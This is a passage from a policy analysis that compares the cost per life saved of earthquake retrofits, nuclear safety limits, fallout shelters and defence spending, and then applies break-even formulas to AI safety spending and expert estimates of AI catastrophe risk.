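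If the work saved 1,000 lives, it would cost $42 million to $175 million per life (own calculation, without discounting). The true cost per life may be lower, because some of the money would pay for modern buildings that hospitals needed anyway, and working hospitals could save people injured elsewhere. But under the law's earlier deadlines, California had already dealt with many of the buildings most likely to collapse, where saving a life was probably cheapest.

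### New Zealand relaxes its rules

New Zealand passed stricter rules for old buildings after the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, which killed 185 people. The rules applied to buildings rated at less than about a third of the standard for new buildings. Owners had 7.5 to 35 years to strengthen or demolish them, depending on the building type and the local earthquake risk.

In 2015 the government expected the policy to cost NZ$777 million and save 330 lives over a century. That is NZ$2.4 million per life without discounting. If all the costs come at the start, it is NZ$7.5 million at a 3% discount rate and NZ$16 million at 7% (own calculations).

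The work turned out to cost much more than that. In September 2025 the government announced that it would drop the percentage rating and focus on the riskiest types of building, such as unreinforced masonry and multistorey concrete. It would exempt Auckland, where strong earthquakes are rare, and let many owners secure only the parts of their buildings that could fall into the street. Its review found that the existing costs were out of proportion to the risk, and ministers estimated that the changes would save more than NZ$8.2 billion.

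Even if relaxing the rules meant that all 330 lives were lost, the government would save about NZ$25 million (roughly US$15 million) per life. The number lost is probably far lower, because the most dangerous buildings must still be fixed, so the abandoned work probably cost more than that per life saved (own calculation). New Zealand's transport agency values a life at about NZ$12.5 million in 2021 prices. The comparison is rough because the two official estimates are ten years apart and may not cover the same work. Still, the decision is better evidence of the most a government will pay to save a life than the vote on reactor filters, because ministers rejected a price fairly close to the official value.

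### Should AI have a probability limit?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell often compares AI with nuclear power. Nuclear plant operators must show regulators, with detailed analysis, that a meltdown is very unlikely. Russell thinks AI developers should likewise have to show, before releasing a system, that the chance of a catastrophe is below a very low limit.

A limit on AI risk borrowed from nuclear safety would depend heavily on which nuclear number was used. The benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year is for core damage, which may kill nobody outside the plant. The goal for prompt deaths is about 1 in 2 million a year for each person living nearby. To meet that goal, an AI catastrophe that killed everyone could have a yearly chance of at most about 1 in 2 million, and one that killed a tenth of humanity at most about 1 in 200,000 (own calculation). Many published estimates of AI risk are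 thousands of times higher, though they vary widely.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung examine such limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold caps the probability of a given amount of harm. A capability threshold names an ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with making a biological weapon, and requires the developer to add safeguards once a system has it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider risk thresholds more principled but much harder to check. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions.

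Regulators have mostly followed the second approach. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable. Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should set risk tiers based on capabilities and may add probability estimates. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Neither the code nor the law sets a maximum probability.

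A probability limit is only useful if someone can tell whether a system meets it. Years without an accident are very little evidence that a system meets a limit of 1 in 2 million. Nuclear analysts therefore break an accident into steps and estimate the probability of each from equipment records, earthquake data and tests. Their results are still uncertain, and a tenfold change in one input could reverse the conclusion about filtered vents. Satorius's analysis also leaves out sabotage and terrorism. An AI analysis would have to include deliberate acts, because misuse by people and harmful plans by AI systems are among the main dangers.

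Russell argues that developers should bear the burden of proof and shouldn't release a system unless someone can show that it is safe enough. This rule is coherent, but it amounts to a ban on the systems it covers when no accepted method of proof exists. Its supporters therefore have to justify the losses from a ban as well as the safety threshold they choose.

In 1979 the NRC's advisory committee defended numerical goals more modestly. It accepted that engineering judgement would often be the main basis for a decision, but thought numbers would still give that judgement a yardstick. Koessler and her colleagues take a similar view. Their capability thresholds would work like the core-damage benchmark, which stands in for a health goal that is harder to apply. But while nuclear engineers can estimate how many deaths core damage would cause, AI developers have no comparably tested way to estimate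 the chance of catastrophe once a system reaches a given level of capability.

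## What do defence and civil defence budgets imply about the price of avoiding catastrophe?

In 1964 the Pentagon calculated that fallout shelters for every American would cost $5.2 billion and save 40 million to 60 million people in a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. That is $87 to $130 per person saved, or roughly $900 to $1,300 in 2024 dollars. If there was a 1% chance of such a war while the shelters lasted, they would have cost about $90,000 to $130,000 per expected life saved (own calculations). By that measure they were cheaper than the collapsible steering column, but the United States never carried out the programme.

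Today's military budgets are much harder to turn into a price per life, because nobody publishes an estimate of how many deaths they prevent.

### What would each survivor have cost?

The shelter figures come from the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964). Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, led the work. His team compared shelters with missile defence, bomber defence, submarine hunting and attacks on Soviet missile sites. They plotted survivors against spending for each option, then moved money between the options until an extra dollar would save the same number of people in any of them. They assumed that the Soviets would know where the defences were and try to kill as many people as possible.

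Fallout shelters always took priority over blast shelters. They keep out radiation from the dust that a nuclear explosion throws up, so they help people far from any target. Many can be ordinary basements. Blast shelters must also withstand the explosion, so they cost more, and they are useful mainly in cities.

*Damage Limiting* (1964), an earlier version by the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, gives the percentage of Americans who would survive a 400-missile attack on cities at several levels of shelter spending. The table shows the cost of each additional step, calculated from those percentages.

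| Step | Extra cost, 1964 dollars | Extra survivors | Cost per survivor, 2024 dollars | Cost per expected life, 1% chance of war | Cost per expected life, 0.1% chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million fallout spaces | $70 million | 17 million | $42 | $4,200 | $42,000 |
| 230 million fallout spaces | $5.7 billion | 29 million | $2,000 | $200,000 | $2.0 million |
| Blast shelters in the 22 largest urban areas | $10.4 billion | 13 million | $8,300 | $830,000 | $8.3 million |
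| Blast shelters in the 100 largest | $6.2 billion | 4 million | $15,000 | $1.5 million | $15 million |

*United States, population 210 million. Own calculation. The chance of war is an assumption and covers the shelters' whole useful life. No discounting.*

At a 1% chance of war, every step costs far less per life saved than the values American agencies now officially place on a life, but at 0.1% the last step costs slightly more.

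These prices are probably too low. Kent's team allowed for people who wouldn't reach a shelter and for later radiation sickness, but people who emerged safely could still have died of hunger or untreated disease. Until the 1980s, scientists also hadn't studied the possibility that smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests. If half the extra survivors had died in the following years, each price in the table would double.

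### Why did the United States decline?

The government did buy the cheapest protection. It surveyed existing buildings for rooms that would keep out radiation, then marked and stocked them. By 1966 the survey had found 140 million spaces, according to the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. McNamara expected 280 million by 1976, at a cost of $1.5 billion.

He thought including shelters in new buildings could add 50 million useful spaces for another $800 million, and save a further 3% to 4% of the population. In a country of about 200 million people, that is around $1,000 to $1,300 per additional survivor in 2024 dollars (own calculation). Congress had just refused him $10 million for a trial, and he asked for the money again. But he rejected spending a further $1 billion on purpose-built shelters, because it would save less than 1% of the population.

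That refusal is one of the few decisions in this field that let us infer anything about the value of a life. The purpose-built shelters would have cost at least $4,800 per survivor in 2024 dollars. Suppose McNamara valued a life at a third of today's official figure, since American incomes were then about a third of today's. If the shelters would have saved 1% of the population, he should have rejected them only if he thought the chance of war during the shelters' lifetime was below about 1 in 1,000. If they would have saved half as many people, the cutoff would be about 1 in 500 (own calculations).

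That would have been a very confident view in 1966. During the Cuban missile crisis four years earlier, President Kennedy had put the odds of war at between one in three and one in two, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. So either McNamara thought the danger had fallen enormously, or he didn't decide by comparing the expected number of lives saved with the cost.

His memoranda suggest the second explanation. McNamara's main aim was to deter an attack by being able to destroy the Soviet Union even after it had struck first. He called this "assured destruction" and treated it as a requirement to be met in full. Limiting American deaths came second and had to compete for money with everything else. In the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, he explained that by building more missiles, the Soviets could prevent the United States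 from guaranteeing that more than 80% of its people would survive. Those missiles would cost the Soviets substantially less than the extra defences would cost the Americans.

This objection is much stronger against missile defence than against shelters. The January 1964 study gives the number of reliable Soviet missiles needed to limit American survivors to 50% at each level of defence. It prices each missile at $25 million, so we can calculate what the Soviets would have had to spend to offset each American increase in defence.

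| American step | American cost | Extra Soviet missiles needed | Soviet cost | American cost per Soviet dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout shelters for everyone | $5.8 billion | 350 | $8.8 billion | $0.70 |
| Missile and bomber defence for 15 areas | $9.3 billion | 170 | $4.3 billion | $2.20 |
| The same for 30 areas | $8.1 billion | 150 | $3.8 billion | $2.20 |
| The same for 60 areas | $12.7 billion | 60 | $1.5 billion | $8.50 |

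*1964 dollars. Own calculation from the study's missile counts and prices.*

The Soviets would have had to spend more than the Americans to cancel the benefit of fallout shelters, but less than half as much to cancel the benefit of missile defence. In the September study, spending $25 billion on missile defence raised the share of survivors from about 52% to 77% if the Soviet force didn't grow, which is only about $4,800 per extra survivor in 2024 dollars (own calculation). If the Soviets spent enough to restore the original death toll, the same money would save nobody.

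Kent's team estimated that spending $28 billion, including $12.8 billion on missile defence and $5.2 billion on shelters, would let 70% of Americans survive an attack by Soviet forces costing $37 billion. That is $0.80 per Soviet dollar, and the team concluded that the United States could limit the damage at a reasonable cost. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent (2008) says this ratio was too favourable. The figures McNamara saw were about $2 per Soviet dollar for 70% survival and probably $6 for 90%.

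Kent blames the error on the official exchange rate between the rouble and the dollar. That is puzzling, because the published study says it priced Soviet weapons as if American manufacturers had built them. But the higher ratio is plausible, since the January study had already put it between 1.9 and 2.6 for 69% survival, depending on how widely the Soviets spread out their missiles.

McNamara concluded that the United States would probably lose this race and should stay out of it. He also foresaw that critics would call a plan for 70% survival a plan for 60 million deaths. He preferred to negotiate a treaty limiting missile defences, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972.

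In 1966 McNamara again rejected the military chiefs' request to deploy Nike-X, the Army's missile-defence system. The lighter of two packages built around it would have cost $10.3 billion and the heavier $19.8 billion, plus running costs. He estimated that the Soviets could restore their ability to retaliate for about $10 billion or $20 billion over ten years. In another draft memorandum to Johnson, he wrote that after such a response "we would be no better off than we were before". He was more open to a limited system costing about $4 billion, partly because it could protect against a small Chinese attack.

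None of this explains why the government didn't build the remaining fallout shelters. Part of the reason may be that the survey had already provided many of the spaces. Shelters also had no powerful supporters in Congress, and people who doubted they would survive a nuclear war saw little point in them.

### Why did Switzerland build them?

Switzerland made the opposite choice, and since the 1960s its law has generally required shelters in new buildings. The country now has about 9 million shelter places, roughly one for every resident. Owners who don't have to build a shelter pay into a public fund instead, and for many years they paid CHF 400 to CHF 800 per place.

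Suppose a shelter place costs CHF 800 and raises its occupant's chance of surviving a war by 20 percentage points, the lower end of the Pentagon's estimate for Americans. If war came, the cost would be CHF 4,000 per life saved. With a 1% chance of war during the shelter's life, the cost is CHF 400,000, or about $450,000, per expected life saved. Building a place usually costs more than the payment, but even at three times the price the shelters would cost about $1.4 million per expected life saved (own calculations, 2024 exchange rate). The 20-point figure is a guess for Switzerland, which might face only fallout from attacks on its neighbours.

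The Swiss had two advantages. They spread the cost over decades by building protection into new construction, which is usually cheaper than adding it later, as is also true of earthquake protection. And because Switzerland was neutral and had no nuclear weapons, its protection gave no rival a reason to build more missiles. Swiss voters and politicians were also willing to make owners pay, while Congress refused even a small trial. Two rich democracies facing the same kind of war therefore made opposite decisions about a measure with a low estimated cost per life.

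### What would today's budgets have to achieve?

For the 2026 budget year, the Trump administration asked for about $1 trillion for national defence. In April 2025 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses budgets for Congress, estimated that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, or about $95 billion a year. The estimate includes the cost of operating the existing missiles, submarines and bombers and replacing many of them, plus an allowance for overruns.

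At the US transport department's value of $14.2 million per life, $95 billion is worth spending if it saves about 6,700 expected lives a year. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million Americans, the forces would have to lower the yearly chance of war by about 0.0067 percentage points (1 in 15,000) to justify the spending. If it would kill 10 million, they would have to lower it by about 0.067 percentage points (1 in 1,500) (own calculations).

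| Cut in the yearly chance of war | Cost per life if 100 million Americans would die | Cost per life if 10 million would die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pp | $95,000 | $950,000 |
| 0.1 pp | $950,000 | $9.5 million |
| 0.01 pp | $9.5 million | $95 million |
| 0.001 pp | $95 million | $950 million |

*United States, at the prices of 2025 to 2034. Own calculation. It counts American deaths only and ignores property.*

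These figures compare having nuclear forces with having none, so they can't tell us whether the last $10 billion is worth spending.

At least one part of the proposed Golden Dome missile shield would have to cut risk by more to justify its cost. In May 2025 the CBO estimated that orbital interceptors able to stop one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea would cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years (2025 dollars). If such a strike would kill a million Americans, the interceptors would be worth their cost only if the strike they prevented had a yearly chance of at least about 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 500 (own calculation). President Trump said that month that the whole shield would cost $175 billion and would stop missiles from anywhere in the world. A shield that could defeat a large Russian attack would be worth far more, but Russia would have the same reason to respond that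 McNamara expected the Soviets to have.

### Is defence a fair benchmark for AI?

The best argument for the comparison is that governments have never waited to measure how often a threat occurs before spending on defence against it. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so nobody could have measured its frequency. McNamara wrote in his memorandum on the 1966–1970 programmes that analysis could clarify such choices but that no mechanical rule could replace judgement.

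In 1966 he worried that the Soviets might combine a large missile defence with accurate missiles carrying several warheads each. He called this "unlikely, but possible", and there was no sign yet that they were developing multiple warheads. He still recommended spending $3.2 billion over five years on Poseidon, a new submarine missile, partly as insurance against a worse threat than expected. That is about $31 billion in 2024 dollars (own calculation). People who worry about AI can fairly ask why the same reasoning shouldn't apply to an unlikely danger from a new technology.

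But McNamara considered even worse Soviet threats and decided they were too unlikely to justify further action. He also knew from American intelligence how many missile launchers the Soviets had, to within a few dozen, though nobody could calculate the chance that the Soviets would fire them.

A second difficulty is that defence spending serves several purposes. An army that deters an invasion also protects allies, gives a government influence abroad and employs people in many politicians' districts. If only a tenth of the $1 trillion is meant to prevent a catastrophe, only $100 billion belongs in the calculation, and the implied price of each life falls to a tenth.

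Even in the 1964 studies, which counted survivors, the choice of defence didn't depend only on lives saved. At high levels of spending, blast shelters would have saved at least as many people per dollar as missile defence if most people got inside. Kent's team still chose missile defence, mainly because it would also have saved factories.

Finally, weapons can add to the danger. Suppose nuclear forces lower the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by 0.1 percentage points but add a 0.05-point chance of nuclear war through accidents and false alarms. If either would kill 100 million Americans, the price per life saved doubles from $950,000 to $1.9 million. If accidents and false alarms add more than 0.1 points, the forces would be expected to cause more deaths than they prevent (own calculation).

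Some of these objections apply less to some AI safety work. Research that helps developers find dangerous flaws in their own systems is like a fallout shelter in that competitors gain little by defeating it, whereas a race to build more powerful systems than a rival's is closer to missile defence, which rivals have more reason to counter.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, but it didn't include a spending figure. The United States spends $95 billion a year on nuclear forces, but most of that money pays for weapons, so the statement can't justify spending the same amount on AI safety.

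In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner noted that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo moon programme each cost about 0.4% of American GDP in their peak years. He took this as evidence that the country could afford enormous investment in AI, which he expected to become a matter of national security. But he was arguing mainly for building powerful AI before China does, so a government persuaded by him could spend at wartime levels and still raise the risk of an AI catastrophe.

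## How large a cut in AI risk would match these prices?

An AI safety programme costing $1 billion would match the US transport department's price of $14.2 million per life if it lowered the chance of every American dying in a catastrophe by about 2 in 10 million (own calculation). Foundations and governments now spend very roughly $1 billion a year on AI safety. Most published estimates of the risk are more than 10,000 times larger than this cut, so there seems to be enough risk for a cut of this size to be possible. But nobody has measured how much of the risk a billion dollars removes.

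### The break-even formula

The break-even risk reduction is the smallest cut in the probability of a catastrophe at which a given sum matches a chosen price per life:

> Break-even risk reduction = spending ÷ (price per life × people who would die)

For the United States, with about 340 million people, this gives:

> $1 billion ÷ ($14.2 million × 340 million) ≈ 0.0000002, or 1 in 4.8 million

If everyone in the country faces the same danger, lowering it by 1 in 4.8 million saves about 70 expected lives.

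| Who would die | Price per life | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Americans | $14.2 million | 1 in 4.8 million | 1 in 480,000 | 1 in 48,000 |
| All Americans | $800,000 (cockpit doors) | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 2,700 |
| All Americans | $180 million (air marshals) | 1 in 61 million | 1 in 6.1 million | 1 in 610,000 |
| A tenth of Americans | $14.2 million | 1 in 480,000 | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 4,800 |
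| One million Americans | $14.2 million | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 140 |
| Everyone in the world | $14.2 million | 1 in 120 million | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Everyone in the world | $2.7 million | 1 in 22 million | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 220,000 |

*Own calculation, without discounting, for a world population of 8.2 billion. The $14.2 million is for base year 2025, the cockpit door and air marshal prices are in roughly 2007 US dollars, and the $2.7 million is the worldwide value from the 2017 asteroid study, in 2024 dollars. Putting the 2007 prices into 2024 dollars would lower the required cuts in those two rows by a third.*

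The required cut applies to the total risk over the whole period that the money affects. A government that spends $1 billion a year for ten years has to lower that risk by 1 in 480,000, ten times the 1 in 4.8 million required for a single $1 billion. Discounting also increases the required cut. If the catastrophe would happen ten years from now, a 7% discount rate roughly doubles the cut required for $1 billion, to 1 in 2.5 million (own calculation).

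A donor who could spend the money anywhere might use a much lower price per life. A reader commenting on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) pointed out that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life in poor countries for about $5,000. To match that price, $1 billion would have to lower the risk of human extinction by about 1 in 41,000 (own calculation). That cut is still small, but it is roughly 120 times the one needed at $14.2 million per American life.

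### Who spends how much now?

Spending on AI safety outside the AI companies is probably around $1 billion a year worldwide (own estimate). Most of the traceable money comes from a few foundations. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of public information on these funders, describes many of its figures as best guesses and notes that some grants may appear twice.

| Funder | Latest yearly figure | What it covers |
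|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | More than double its 2025 giving | The largest funder; some grants are not public |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $350 million in 2026, if the first half's pace continues | Mostly other donors' money |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion planned for 2026 | All causes, including medicine; the AI safety share is unclear |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million in 2026 | Also the welfare of AI systems |
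| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million planned for 2026 | Mostly AI, some biosecurity |
| Lightcone Commons | About $20 million in its first round | New in 2026 |

*US dollars at current prices.*

The funders other than Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation give about $330 million to $500 million. For Longview, the lower figure counts only the money it had moved by June (own calculation). Including Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation, the two largest funders, could easily bring the total close to $1 billion.

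Government budgets are smaller but harder to add up. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, reported an annual budget of about £66 million (roughly $85 million) in 2025. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. These sums also pay for work on fraud and other crimes that could not kill a large share of humanity. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a study of the field's funding and publications, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That may no longer be true, with foundations giving much more in 2026. The same study counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups, but those investors expect a return, so it isn't a cost in the way a grant is.

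The companies that build AI may spend more on safety than everyone else combined. They don't publish separate safety budgets, which would be hard to draw up because the same work often serves both safety and sales. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it less likely to do something harmful and also easier to sell. Safety and commercial researchers also share the same chips. For a company that spends $20 billion a year on research and computing, the safety budget would be $200 million if 1% of that counts as safety work and $1 billion if 5% does (own illustration). Public pledges are not a reliable guide to actual spending. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superhuman AI, but it dissolved the team responsible less than a year later.

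Older totals are much lower. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020, and Impatient_Longtermist gives just over $100 million for 2024. Part of the apparent rise comes from differing definitions, because the overview counts only research on risks from very advanced AI, such as extinction, and leaves out most of what governments call AI safety.

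Even $1 billion is only about 0.003% of American GDP (own calculation). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls the underinvestment "colossal", but a small budget can be enough if more money would achieve little.

### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

In the latest survey by AI Impacts, a research group, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no time limit. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, says that AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. They answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026.

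A year earlier, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found a median of 5%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3% while the median doubled. People tend to answer in round numbers, and across three versions of the latest question just 51% of respondents said 10% or more, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

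People could also be disempowered without being killed. If half of the 10% is the chance that people lose control but survive, only the other 5% should count in a calculation of lives saved (own illustration).

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presents critics' view that the survey makes people's fears look larger than they are. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked the question in four different ways in 2023, and the median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. This is good evidence that the wording of any one question didn't create the result, but it can't show that the researchers know the answer. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

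Kauk also asked 241 AI models the question, and their median answer was 10%. Their agreement with the surveys is almost no extra evidence, because the surveys were probably in their training data. Polls, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of the models' explanations.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks a question that fits the break-even formula better, about the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives its expert panel's answers from May and June 2026. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at most tasks by 2030, those figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. These experts disagree widely too. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found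 that differences between people account for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts.

The lowest careful estimates come from superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting ordinary political and economic events. In a 2022 FRI tournament, they put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, while specialists put it at about 3%. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has put it below 0.01%. Others reject AI doomsday scenarios without giving a number. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI on risk, said in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) that the arguments "just don't really hold water".

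At the other end, Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton thinks 10% is not unreasonable but says "nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

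| Estimate | Event and horizon | Chance | Share of the risk $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Extinction, no stated horizon | below 0.01% | more than 1 in 480 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.4% | 1 in 19,000 |
| FRI experts, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% killed, by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 9,700 |
| FRI experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% killed, by 2100 | 10% | 1 in 48,000 |
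| AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment, no horizon | 10% | 1 in 480,000 |

*The last column is an own calculation at $14.2 million per American life. It assumes that a tenth of Americans die in the FRI rows and all of them in the others.*

The chance of catastrophe only sets an upper limit on how much a programme can reduce it. If the risk is 0.4%, a programme can lower it by at most 0.4 percentage points. If the risk is below 1 in 4.8 million, spending $1 billion would fail the test even if it removed the risk completely. None of the estimates in the table is nearly that low, so someone who accepts LeCun's figure can still support the spending if it removes at least about 1/480 of the risk.

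Spending to reduce AI risk may do little good even if the risk is very high. Suppose a programme cuts by 1% the *odds* that AI will kill everyone. That removes 0.09 percentage points from a 10% risk and 0.25 points from a 50% risk, but only about 0.01 points from a 99% risk, the same as from a 1% risk (own calculation).

### How much risk does a dollar remove?

Published figures for AI risk come from models and expert judgement because there is no record of AI catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley, and Jones, also have to assume how well spending reduces that risk.

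*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between building more capable AI, making it safer and serving customers. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage, so research done early protects more. The company starts with 5% of its computing power in safety. If it shifts more to safety from serving customers, they lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during an 18-month sprint to very advanced AI, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%. If the starting risk is 75%, it falls to 51%.

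A fall in risk of 11 percentage points would make the research very cheap. If the lost services were worth $50 billion and the catastrophe killed every American, each expected life saved would cost about $1,300. If the research worked only a thousandth as well, each would cost $1.3 million (own illustration). But Gan describes the result as a conditional scenario built from judgements about risk. The model assumes the effect of safety research, so its result isn't evidence that the effect is real. Gan's catastrophe is also a permanent loss of human control, which may not kill everyone.

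For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the risks without new precautions, but above 10% for only five with practical precautions. Even with those precautions, the chance stayed above 5% for all 24.

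Lowering the chance of a million deaths by one percentage point saves 10,000 expected lives, worth $27 billion at $2.7 million each (own calculation). These answers are harder to use because the definition counts financial losses as well as deaths, so a financial crash could meet the threshold without killing anybody.

Another approach is to break the effect into steps, as nuclear engineers do with accidents. Suppose the risk is 2% and would kill every American. A $1 billion research programme has a 10% chance of producing a useful technique that nobody else would have found in time. Half of the developers who matter adopt it, which halves its effect, and full adoption would remove 5% of the risk. Then:

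> 2% × 10% × 50% × 5% = 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000

That saves 17,000 expected lives at about $59,000 each. If each of the last three numbers is ten times too high, the cost per life rises to $59 million (own illustration). Each guess sounds reasonable by itself, but together they determine whether the programme costs less per life saved than a collapsible steering column or more than a rear-view camera.

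### Does more money buy less?

The next dollar probably removes less risk than the average dollar spent so far. The asteroid searches cost much more per life saved once astronomers had found the largest objects, and AI safety funders presumably also support the most promising work first. If every doubling of spending removes the same amount of risk, an extra dollar removes a tenth as much risk when the field spends $1 billion as when it spends $100 million (own illustration). Budgets have also grown faster than anyone can train experienced researchers.

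Unlike asteroid detection, AI safety research may yield more per dollar than it did in 2015, because researchers can now study systems that behave in some of the ways they used to worry about only in theory. Some experiments also need a large budget. Past grants don't show which effect is larger. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that research on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, attracted 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Much of the work evidently had other funding, so dividing its results by those grants would make the results look far cheaper than they were.

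### Can safety work add to the danger?

Some safety research also makes AI more useful, which attracts investment and speeds up the development of dangerous systems. For example, safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers, which companies later used to turn raw language models into popular chatbots. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an agenda for research on extinction risk, acknowledges that it is very hard to forecast whether a given line of research will raise or lower the danger.

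Even a slight increase in the chance of rapid AI progress could outweigh the cut in risk needed to justify a programme. In FRI's forecasts, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 8 percentage points higher if progress is rapid. If a $1 billion programme made rapid progress 0.01 percentage points more likely, it would add 8 in a million to the risk of catastrophe. That is about four times the cut needed to justify the programme if the catastrophe would kill a tenth of Americans (own calculation). This calculation assumes that speed causes the whole difference between the two forecasts, but the experts weren't asked whether it does.

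*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes the opposite view, that safety research lowers the risk of extinction and is unlikely to backfire. This seems too confident about safety research as a whole, but there are good reasons to believe it about some. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make their products follow instructions and would have found ways to do it anyway, so a safety researcher who finds one first speeds up AI development only a little. A funder worried about backfiring can choose work that does even less to make the next model more powerful, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and watching for misuse.

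### From cheap to hopeless

The final table gives the cost per expected life saved for a $1 billion programme under three sets of assumptions. The starting risks of 0.4%, 2% and 10% come from the estimates above. The share of people killed and the share of the risk removed are guesses, and the share removed is net of any danger the programme adds. The cost per life in the low case is 25,000 times that in the high case. The share of the risk removed accounts for the largest factor, 100, while the starting risk accounts for a factor of 25 and the share of people killed for a factor of 10.

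| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.4% | 2% | 10% |
| Share of people killed | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of the risk removed by $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected American lives saved | 1.4 | 340 | 34,000 |
| Cost per American life | $740 million | $2.9 million | $29,000 |
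| Cost per life, whole world | $30 million | $120,000 | $1,200 |

*Own calculation, in current US dollars, without discounting. It leaves out injuries, property and future generations.*

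## What do published cost-benefit studies say about AI risk?

Two studies conclude that governments should spend far more on preventing an AI catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley find that a $400 billion package against AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear war would save American lives at about $2.2 million each, but AI accounts for only about 3% of the package. Jones finds that the United States should usually spend at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk alone, but his model seems to leave out most of the cost of that spending.

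### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Because the world has fewer than 9 billion people, an average American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. That makes the risk of dying this way in the next ten years about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car crash.

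The package would pay for prototype vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley assume that it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic (United States, 2021 dollars):

> 0.1 pp × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 pp less risk for each American
>
> 0.055 pp × 330 million people = 181,500 expected lives
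>
> 181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion
>
> $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

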